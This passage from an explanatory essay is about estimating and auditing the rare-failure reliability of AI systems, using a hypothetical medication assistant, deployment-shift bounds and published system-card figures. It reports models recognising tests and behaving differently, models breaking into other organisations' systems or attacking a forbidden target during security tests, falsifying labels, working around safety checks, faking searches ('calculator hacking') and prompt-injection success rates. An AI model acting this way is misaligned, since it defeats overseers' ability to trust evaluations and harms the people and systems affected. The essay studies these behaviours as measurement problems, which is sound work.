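A company can test the forecast directly by holding out its deepest data. With 10,000 scored questions, it could fit the line to a random 1,000, forecast the highest score among the other 9,000, and repeat this with many random splits, because a single split can be very misleading. In one published example from the password game, the forecast was 10.1 orders of magnitude too low, a larger error than in 199 of 200 other splits of the same prompts. If the 10,000 questions include one of kind C, about 90% of the splits will hold it out, and the company will see the forecast miss it. But the 10,000 may well include none, and the check provides no information about the tail beyond depth 4.

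Errors can also cancel out when an assessor pools different groups, so the fit should be stable across subsets. *Diagnostic Tools for Extreme Value Regression Models* (Mackay, Richards and Jonathan, 2026) provides plots and a test statistic for comparing the quality of a fit between regions of the data. The medication company could compare children's doses with adults', or one month with the next. If risk rises faster in one group, that group may dominate the deep tail even though the pooled fit looks good. The result depends on how the assessor divides the data, and small groups have few high scores. Belzile and Davison suggest at least 20 scores above the threshold, but a 3,000-question test contains only about 30 kind B questions.

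Reading the worst cases takes little effort and may reveal clusters that nobody thought to define. If the ten riskiest questions all concern children's doses, the line is a forecast about children's doses. If they are as varied as Zhou's fragments of code and boilerplate, one curve is unlikely to fit them. But reading can't reveal a cluster that is absent from the test. In the password game, when the deployment part contained a highly effective optimized attack, the ten highest test scores included no such attack 89.5% of the time. Still, a pharmacist who sees only children's doses on the list may ask why there are no questions about transplant patients, and the testers can then add some.

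Finally, the assessor should state an interval around the forecast. One way is to resample the test questions many times, refit the tail each time and measure how much the forecast varies. The assessor should repeat this with several thresholds and curves because, as Belzile and Davison note, analysts often ignore the uncertainty from choosing a threshold. This interval reflects sampling noise and some of the uncertainty about curvature, but it leaves out kinds of scenario that never appeared in the test.

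The 3/n rule still applies to kinds of question the test missed. After 1,000 questions with no risk above the limit, an unseen dangerous kind could make up as much as 0.3% of all questions, at 95% confidence. The test alone therefore supports a depth of only about 2.5, and claiming any greater depth means assuming that the test missed no dangerous kind of question.

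## Checking whether the score holds in deployment

A tail-depth score describes one version of a system and one set of scenario frequencies. Once people start using the system, both can change. Deployment shift is any difference between testing and use, and the remedy depends on what has changed:

| What changes | Example for the medication assistant | Can reweighting correct the score? |
|---|---|---|
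| Frequencies of known kinds | A transplant clinic recommends the assistant | Yes, if the tests measured each kind's risk |
| Kinds of scenario | Doctors start prescribing a new drug | No, the company has to test questions about it |
| Users' behaviour | Patients reword questions to get past a safety check | Partly, for wordings that the company has tested |
| The system | The company switches to a newer model | No, the company has to repeat the tests |

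Reweighting keeps the measured risks and replaces the old frequencies:

new failure rate = Σ (new share of each kind × measured risk of that kind)

The importance-sampling test with 10,000 questions of each kind would let the company reweight the risks for any mix of kinds A, B and C without asking more questions. An ordinary test of 3,000 questions usually contains no kind C question, so it would give no estimate of kind C's risk to reweight. Even a good measurement goes out of date if the questions within a kind change. For example, the clinic's patients may take more drugs than the patients in the test, which would make kind C riskier as well as more common.

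For a new kind of scenario, the company has no measured risk to put into the formula, and good results on familiar scenarios are a weak guide to that risk. A Stanford team compared more than 500 image-recognition models on five measures of reliability and found that most changes to training improved only one measure. For instance, adding edited copies of the training images helped models handle slightly unfamiliar images but didn't clearly improve their confidence estimates.

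Users' adaptation is harder to correct for because it is a response to the system. If a check sends transplant questions to a pharmacist, patients who want an immediate answer may learn to leave out the word "transplant". More kind C questions then reach the assistant, with less of the information it needs. The simulations of ChatGPT use by Williams and colleagues stop after the new model's reply, so they can't show how users would react to it. The researchers also simulated several turns in preliminary experiments but saw no meaningful improvement.

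A system needs new tests after it changes, even if its name stays the same. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) gives separate safety results for an update to two existing models.

### How many nines a shift can cost

A company may not know the new frequencies exactly but still be able to limit how far they have moved. Let P(x) be the old probability of scenario x, P′(x) the new one and R(x) its risk. If no scenario becomes more than c times as common, then:

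new failure rate = Σ P′(x) × R(x) ≤ c × Σ P(x) × R(x) = c × old failure rate

The score therefore loses at most log₁₀ c nines. The same bound applies to a pass-or-fail depth, because the share of scenarios above the limit can't grow more than c-fold. If kind C becomes ten times as common, the bound is one nine, and the actual loss is 0.9, from 5.2 nines to 4.3.

Extrapolation requires such a limit only in the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum show that if high scores are at most c times as common in use as in testing, an assessor can allow for the shift by forecasting for c times as many scenarios. If c is 10, the company would use its forecast for the worst of a million questions as its forecast for the worst of 100,000 questions in use. This adjustment accounts for the shift but not for the forecast's ordinary errors.

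The first bound fails for new kinds of scenario, whose frequency rises from zero. The total variation distance d, which earlier measured how well a test suite matched real driving, does allow for them. The change in the failure rate is:

new failure rate − old failure rate = Σ [P′(x) − P(x)] × R(x)

Only scenarios that have become more common can add to this sum. Their probabilities have risen by a total of d, and no risk exceeds 1, so the failure rate can rise by at most d.

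This bound is much looser. Suppose that 0.09% of all questions move from kind A to kind C, so that kind C's share rises tenfold, as before, from 0.01% to 0.1%. Then d is 0.0009. If the company knew only d, it would have to allow for a failure rate of 907 in a million, or 3.0 nines, when the true rate is 52 in a million. If it also knew that no question had a risk above 1 in 20, it could multiply d by that risk to limit the increase to 45 in a million, which is almost exactly the true increase.

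A five-nines claim allows 10 failures in a million questions, and the assistant already fails on about 7. The company can therefore tolerate a d of only 3 in a million. By the 3/n rule, the company would need to log a million questions, none of an unfamiliar kind, to show that unfamiliar questions are that rare.

### Similar distributions with different tails

Other common measures of similarity don't solve this problem. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that both can be arbitrarily small while the scores that one scenario in n reaches are arbitrarily far apart, if n is large enough.

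Their proof constructs an example in which the risk scores in testing fall off exponentially, and one scenario in n scores above ln n. In deployment, a fraction 2/n of the scenarios score higher by ln n + D, where D is the gap the proof needs to produce.

If n is a million and D is 10, the one-in-a-million score is 13.8 in testing and at least 23.8 in deployment, but the KL divergence is at most 0.00003 and the Wasserstein distance at most 0.00005. Increasing the gap to 1,000 would raise these limits only to about 0.003 and 0.002. Both measures average over all scenarios, so two in a million hardly affect them. Those two could be questions about a new drug that the medication assistant always gets wrong.

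Under the proposition, a very cautious forecast could still be high enough at a given deployment size. But a company can't defend a deep score by showing that its test questions and users' questions look alike on average.

Schwarzer and Niekum also measured the effect of a shift in their password game. They drew the 44 test prompts from the mildest of five prompt families and the 891 deployment prompts from the other four. The squared error of the forecasts rose from 3.08 to 13.83, and the forecasts were too low in 67 of 70 cases.

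| | Squared error without the shift | Squared error with the shift | Typical error with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.08 | 13.83 | 5,200-fold |
| Original model, forecasts corrected afterwards | 0.74 | 1.18 | 12-fold |
| Model trained to have a predictable tail | 0.07 | 0.46 | 5-fold |

Training reduced the squared error by an average factor of 58.7 with the shift, about the same as the 60.6 without it. The researchers trained on samples from the harsher families, with different passwords from those in the final test. The simple correction also needed such samples, and it removed most of the error without changing the model.

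In the harder version of the game, ordinary training against leaks did nearly as well as the new method (a squared error of 1.16 compared with 0.84). All these methods can help a company that knows which shift is coming and can collect examples. The experiments didn't test an unexpected shift.

### Reusing evidence from old conditions

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a compromise between discarding all the old test results after a shift and using them as if nothing had changed. It considers a self-driving car that has driven safely in a city through the winter and now has to drive there in summer. The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs.

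In one example, an assessor wants to show that a car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The assessor is 80% confident for each season that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 in summer. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, adding the winter evidence raises the confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. Further winter driving adds less and less.

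Those confidences seem too high. The formula for a clean test gives 82.7% for the summer scenarios alone. With the winter scenarios added, at least one prior that fits all the stated beliefs gives only 84.7%. By these figures, the winter driving would be worth at most about 160 summer scenarios, so the published exchange rate is still plausible as a rough guide.

Old evidence is useful here only because the assessor has reason to think the new conditions are no worse. The medication company might reasonably believe this when spring turns to summer, but not when a transplant clinic starts using the assistant. The method also assumes that the car stays the same. The example is about three nines, far shallower than most of the scores for which the method would be needed.

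### When the system recognizes a test

Everything so far assumes that a system has the same risk in a given scenario whether or not it is being tested. Some language models can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the measured R(x) is wrong, and reweighting P(x) can't correct it.

Suppose the medication assistant double-checks its answers only when a question looks like part of a test, so it fails on kind C 1 time in 200 in testing and 1 time in 20 in use. The company would measure 5.6 nines, but users would still get 5.2. Testing can also make a model look less reliable than it is in use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well models recognize tests, includes the possibility that a model misbehaves in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences.

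Most tests are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test or from real use. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations from every group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The signs in its reasoning were mostly obvious ones, such as exam-style questions.

A model that recognizes a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or act on the knowledge if it does. In the same study, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of conversations from alignment tests, which check for deception and similar misconduct, and in 0.018% of real conversations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models took covert actions, and other work in which the effect varied in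 size and direction between models.

Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, suggest that the problem is growing. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

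This makes a perfect test result hard to interpret. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) reports giving models very difficult hacking exercises that included a second target they weren't supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that second target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, and says readers should weigh such results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

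In October 2025, Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's results on a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model often showed that it recognized the scenarios, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind. When a model recognizes the test scenarios, withholding its tail-depth score is better than publishing a flattering one with a footnote.

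Counting how often a model says it is being tested is only a partial check. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam mentioned being tested at similar rates in safety tests and in real traffic, except in tests of attacks on its safeguards, but cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six open models to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The classifiers scored above 0.7 for all six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

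Discarding the conversations in which a model mentions a test doesn't help much either, because those may be the scenarios where it would otherwise fail. The total variation argument gives a worst case. Suppose a test is so realistic that the model recognizes it only 0.018% of the time, but the model would have failed in all of those scenarios in real use. The failure rate in real use would then be 180 in a million higher than measured, so the test alone couldn't support more than 3.7 nines. This assumption is very pessimistic for honest mistakes about drug doses, but less so for deliberate misbehaviour, which a model might avoid whenever it recognized a test.

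More realistic tests reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, all three measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic. However, replaying conversations covers only situations that already occur in use. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that some awareness may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise in high-stakes tasks that nobody currently gives to models. A model could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it is being tested.

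### How forecasts compared with failure rates in use

The best recent evidence on whether test results carry over to deployment comes from the same study by Williams and colleagues. They forecast how often three GPT-5 models would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then measured the rates after release. The 60 forecasts correlated with the measured rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. They were generally within a factor of two to five of those rates, a difference of 0.3 to 0.7 nines.

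The correlation is high partly because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation, which beat that assumption for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation was more useful for kinds whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, beating the assumption for eight of the 11.

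The simulation was also better than OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. For changes of at least 1.5-fold in disallowed content, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, while the tests on difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. This 21-fold error would lower a score from 4.8 nines to 3.5.

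Most of the error came from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, so knowing the scenario frequencies perfectly wouldn't have removed it. In later work on coding tasks, the researchers gave their simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. Another model had to pick the real continuation from a pair, a test in which an indistinguishable simulation would be chosen 50% of the time. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these additions.

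None of this tests very deep scores. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

### Monitoring and expiry

After release, the company can measure directly how often each kind of question arrives, because sorting questions by kind is much easier than judging whether each answer is harmful. At 10 million questions a day, the medication assistant normally receives about 42 kind C questions an hour. If that rises to 420, the company can see the change within an hour, reweight its old results and lower the score before it has confirmed any additional failures. A clinic with 1,000 questions a day receives a kind C question about every ten days and would need weeks to notice the same shift.

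The company can also use live questions to test an extrapolated score, by comparing the highest risk scores in use with those from testing at every depth that both samples reach. In the earlier example, where the test had no kind C questions, the company would expect the worst of 100,000 questions to have a risk of about 1 in 540. The assistant receives that many questions in 14 minutes, and about ten of them are of kind C. If the company privately generated 100 more answers to each of the 100,000 questions, a typical kind C question would produce five harmful answers, far too many for a risk of 1 in 540. This check takes 10 million extra answers and a reliable judge, so the company would probably run it only on an occasional sample.

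Monitoring is most useful if the company decides in advance what would make it withdraw the score. For a claim of five nines, it could use these triggers:

| What the company observes | What it does |
|---|---|
| Kind C rises above 0.016% of questions | Withdraws the claim, because the reweighted failure rate exceeds 10 in a million |
| More than 30 questions a day fit no tested kind | Suspends the claim until it has tested them, because they alone could use up the remaining margin |
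| Risk scores in use are clearly higher than the forecast | Withdraws any depth that relied on extrapolation |
| People confirm more than 117 harmful answers in a day | Investigates, because a rate of 10 in a million would produce that many on fewer than one day in 20 |
| The model, its instructions or its tools change | Treats the score as expired and repeats the tests |

The assistant's true average is 70 harmful answers a day, so the fourth trigger would almost never go off by chance. But it works only if the company finds nearly all the failures. If patients report one harmful answer in 100, the company will hear of fewer than one a day, and even a large increase will take a long time to show.

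Developers sometimes revise published safety claims. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, describes how the company will track, investigate and disclose misbehaviour, and came with six reports from the previous six months. Other companies can use such reports to find kinds of scenario that their own tests lack.

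A score should also have an expiry date, in case a change sets off none of the triggers. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation, but users experience it whatever the cause. How long a score should last depends on how fast the frequencies change and how much margin the score has. Because kind C has room to grow only 1.6-fold, the medication company should probably recalculate its score every week, even if it repeats the full tests much less often.

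## Writing a tail-depth claim and judging someone else's

A company has to report its test results in a way that other people can check. The medication assistant fails on about 7 questions in a million, so calling it "five nines safe" would be roughly true. But a hospital deciding whether to buy it couldn't tell from that phrase what the company tested, what it counted as a failure or whether the hospital's own patients would see the same rate.

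### What a claim should contain

Suppose the company takes 10 million questions at random from its records, has the assistant answer each one once, and asks pharmacists to read every answer that its judge model flags. They confirm 70 harmful answers. The company could report the result like this:

| Item | The company's statement |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2, with the instructions and drug database in use on 1 November 2026 |
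| Base distribution | Questions sent through the consumer app in October. The company owns the records, and an outside evaluator drew the sample. Hospital accounts and users who opted out are missing. |
| Scenario | One question, in the user's own words |
| Failure | An answer that would lead the user to take a harmful dose or combination of drugs |
| Judge error | Pharmacists read all 1,070 flagged answers. The judge also caught all of 300 known harmful answers, so it probably misses no more than 1%. |
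| Summary | 7.0 failures per million questions, or 5.2 nines. One question in 10,000 is of a kind with a risk above 1 in 1,000 (depth 4), and the average risk on those questions is 5%. |
| 95% interval | 5.5 to 8.8 failures per million, or 5.1 to 5.3 nines. For the risky kind, a risk of 3.7% to 6.5%. |
| Observed or extrapolated | All observed |
| Exposure | 10 million questions a day, so about 70 harmful answers a day, of which 50 go to the thousand people who ask about rare drug combinations |
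| Expiry | After a week, or sooner if the system changes, rare combinations exceed 0.016% of questions, or more than 30 questions a day fit no tested kind |

"Five nines safe" covers only part of the summary row.

The row on extrapolation would matter more if the company had scored only 1,000 questions. It could have reported a depth of 4.6 with a limit of 10%, as in the earlier straight-line example, but it would have had to add that its observations stopped at depth 3, where the risk was 1 in 1,000, and that everything deeper came from the fitted line.

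The exposure row matters because equal failure rates can mean very different amounts of harm. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on simulated conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimate that ChatGPT has about 46,200 such conversations a month and Claude about 2,300. At that rate, ChatGPT would give roughly 5,800 inadequate responses a month and Claude roughly 290.

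Yu and colleagues also advise developers to call a test result an "observed frequency" or "empirical rate", because readers are more likely to apply a "probability" to untested situations. Their review suggests that the row on the base distribution would be new to many developers, since only 34% of the 210 safety tests it covered came with a statement of which risks the test left out.

### Auditing "five nines safe"

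If the company publishes only the three words, a reader can ask for the rest. Some answers are bad enough to justify rejecting the claim:

| Question | An answer that should lead a reader to reject the claim |
|---|---|
| Which version did you test? | "The previous one, but the new one is better." |
| Where did the questions come from? | "We wrote a representative set ourselves." |
| What is one scenario? | "One sentence of an answer." |
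| Who decided what was harmful? | "Our judge model. We haven't compared it with people." |
| Five nines of what? | "No type of question went over our limit, which we set after the test." |
| How many questions did you test? | "Three thousand, and none of them failed." |
| How much did you extrapolate? | "Most of it, but the line fitted very well." |
| How many times did you run the test? | "Until it passed." |
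| How many people will use it? | "That doesn't affect the score." |
| When does the claim expire? | "It doesn't." |

Three thousand questions without a failure support only three nines under the 3/n rule. Counting sentences instead of answers inflates the score, just as cutting a drive into shorter scenarios does, and can add a nine if answers average ten sentences.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. It describes cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have been online, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set the first search had missed.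 It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts would be 4.7 nines, while four in 481 million would be 8.1. The wider search is better evidence that Anthropic didn't overlook other incidents, but a poor basis for a failure rate. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed even preliminary signs of internet access, and an offline model can't break into anyone's system. An auditor should ask how many of the scenarios gave the system a chance to fail.

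*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) offers a much longer audit, listing 57 ways a test can mislead the people who rely on it and 196 remedies. One of the 57 is that developers can run a test as often as they like. An assistant exactly at the five-nines limit has a 5% chance of passing a 300,000-question test, but a 51% chance of passing at least once if the company tries 14 times with new questions each time.

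Their method gives a test points for each remedy it uses, based on how much the remedy reduces the likelihood or severity of a problem. All 26 tests they scored had significant weaknesses in at least one of five areas. But the scoring depends on judgement. When five of the researchers separately assessed the same test, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 remedies. A total score also allows many small remedies to make up for one fatal flaw, so it seems safer to reject a claim over a single bad answer.

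### Comparing two systems

Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same scenario distribution, failure measure and judge. Suppose two companies sell identical medication assistants and neither has people review the flagged answers. If one company's judge wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 10,000 and the other's wrongly flags 1 in a million, the assistants will score 4.0 and 5.1 nines.

Even a fair comparison can give a misleading winner if it uses a single number. Suppose a rival's assistant makes more mistakes on everyday questions but is much better on rare drug combinations:

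| Kind of question | Where it lies in the tail | The company's assistant | The rival's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above depth 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| B | Depth 2 to 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| C | Below depth 4 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |
| Overall failure rate | | 6.98 per million | 6.94 per million |

Both assistants have 5.2 nines, but their pass-or-fail depths depend on the limit. The company's assistant has a depth of 4 whether the limit is 1 in 5,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The rival's depth is 2 at a limit of 1 in 5,000, 4 at 1 in 1,000, and infinite at 1 in 100, because none of its risks exceeds that last limit. Each company could therefore choose a limit that makes its own product look safer.

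Plotting risk against depth avoids the choice. The rival's curve shows higher risk down to depth 4 and lower risk beyond it, so a buyer can see that the company's assistant is better for ordinary users and the rival's is better for transplant patients. For a group that asks kind C questions ten times as often, the company's assistant has 4.3 nines and the rival's has 4.9.

The graph should also show where the observations end. A test of 3,000 questions usually contains no kind C question, so both curves would stop before they cross, and the company's assistant would look better throughout. Fitted lines could extend the curves, but both extrapolations would be uncertain, so a crossing that appears only in the extrapolated part is weak evidence that the ranking changes.

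A comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes close to meeting these conditions. Researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol the same 54,218 coding tasks, taken from the work of OpenAI staff. Simulated tools responded to the models' actions, and a monitoring model graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

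Astra received a grade of 1 or 2 on 13.62% of the tasks, compared with 19.46% for Sol. Astra received 34 grades of 3 or higher (3.2 nines), compared with 73 for Sol (2.9 nines). Astra therefore misbehaved less often in both minor and serious ways, although it searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

Neither model received a grade of 4 across 54,218 tasks. That supports a claim of at most 4.3 nines, and only if the monitor would have recognised behaviour that deserved a 4. On 9.6% of the tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness hardly changed the gap in serious misbehaviour. OpenAI cautions that the results mainly describe use inside the company, because outside customers give the models different work.

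### One number or a profile

A curve for each system is already more than a single score. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, go further and measure agents in twelve ways, grouped into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task give the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
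| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures, plus a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The team at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves browsing the web and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The other 24 tasks in the original airline set contained errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked it how confident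 it was in its results.

They found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy had risen much more. On GAIA, reliability had barely improved. Most models handled broken tools well but were more easily disrupted by reworded instructions. Newer models were better at stating an overall level of confidence that matched their accuracy, but not consistently better at identifying which tasks they had got wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs.

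Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the full scores, shows why the measures need to be read together. For a task with success rate p, the outcome-consistency score is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency is 1 for an agent that always succeeds and also for one that always fails. The least accurate agent on the site succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

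The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Its rank correlation with accuracy is about 0.88 across the 15 agents, and the three most accurate agents are all among the top four for reliability. So the average adds little to the ranking by accuracy, and most of the new information is in the separate measures.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of this average because serious violations are rare. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still get an excellent average. They report safety separately and treat any decline in it as unacceptable, whatever the other scores are. The safety score is:

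safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

This is a sensible decision, but the safety score is still an average. The researchers give low-severity violations a weight of 0.25 and high-severity ones a weight of 1. An agent with one high-severity violation in 100 tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does an agent with four low-severity ones. The study also has too few tasks to measure far into the tail. If an agent broke no rules on any of the 191 tasks, the 3/n rule would support a claim of only 1.8 nines, and repeating the same tasks would add little evidence.

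In *New Paper*, an essay about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that agents acting on their own in high-stakes settings need three to five nines of accuracy before unpredictable failures stop being a problem. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. Like Karpathy, they expect each nine to be about as hard as the one before. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, and that a straight-line projection of their results would reach perfect reliability in three years.

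The most accurate agent on the Princeton site succeeds 80% of the time, or 0.7 nines, although developers have since released stronger models. The proposed threshold is hard to apply without a unit and an exposure. If the medication assistant answers 10 million questions a day, three nines would allow 10,000 harmful answers daily and five nines would allow 100.

Still, even advocates of twelve measures state their threshold on a single scale. A regulator can require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours and reject an aircraft that doesn't meet that standard. But it can't do much with a consistency score of 0.77 and a robustness score of 0.97 until someone decides how high each must be and whether a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. Buyers have the same problem when one product is more consistent and another is more robust.

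Rabanser and colleagues object that a single failure probability requires a definition of failure, a distribution of tasks and a set of operating conditions, and that nobody has settled these for general-purpose agents. This objection is strong against "five nines safe" but weaker against a claim that states all three. The medication company can define all three because its assistant does one job. The maker of an agent that can use any website would have to make a separate claim for each main type of work.

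A threshold and a profile can also use the same scale. For the medication assistant, the most useful profile is the failure rate for each kind of question, which is 6 nines for kind A, 4 for kind B and 1.3 for kind C. If a regulator required five nines overall and at least three for every kind, the assistant would fail because of kind C. The Princeton measure of outcome consistency would not reveal this problem, because the assistant's average is 0.99997.

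### What developers publish now

No AI developer seems to publish a tail quantile or an extrapolated depth for a released model, even though Anthropic helped develop the straight-line method in 2025. Developers mostly publish observed rates. Besides the 54,218 simulated tasks, OpenAI's system card for Astra includes a test by Apollo Research in which the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single model outputs) that the company monitored. Waymo publishes crash rates per million miles for several levels of severity.

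Any of these figures can be converted to nines, but the results aren't comparable:

| Published result | Unit | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: falsified labels | One run of the same task | 2.8 |
| OpenAI: misbehaviour of grade 3 or higher | One simulated coding task | 3.2 |
| Anthropic: worked around safety checks | One monitored completion | More than 4 |
| Waymo: crashes with serious injury or death | One mile | 8 |

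Apollo's figure is an elicitation probability for one situation, while OpenAI's is an average over many situations. Anthropic's rate is per completion and would be different per task. If a coding task takes 100 completions, 1 in 10,000 completions could mean as many as 1 in 100 tasks. Anthropic's rate also leaves out anything the monitoring missed.

Some published results do give a point or a curve in the tail. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post criticising Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, quotes a figure for how often the model's awareness of being tested influenced its behaviour. Judges scored the influence from 1 to 10, and 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. That is the survival function at one cut-off, with a depth of only 0.4. Reporting the share above 8 or 9 as well would show whether the most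 extreme cases were also becoming more common.

For attacks, OpenAI reports how risk grows with the number of attempts. Across 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI repeatedly warns that error rates from its deliberately difficult tests don't represent ordinary use, so readers shouldn't convert them into tail-depth scores.

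Developers describe the risk of catastrophe in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe misalignment of an unknown and pervasive kind "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Both companies' safety frameworks also set thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that is a different question from how often it fails. Words are probably more honest than a number here, because nobody has enough data to estimate the probability of such a rare event. But two readers may understand "low" very differently, and neither can check it against a count.

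For less extreme failures, developers could report depth with methods they already have. OpenAI could run each of its 54,218 tasks 100 times and plot the share of tasks above each level of risk. The curve would extend to about depth 4.7, but producing it would take more than five million simulated runs. Even then, 100 runs per task would be too few to measure a risk much below 1 in 100.
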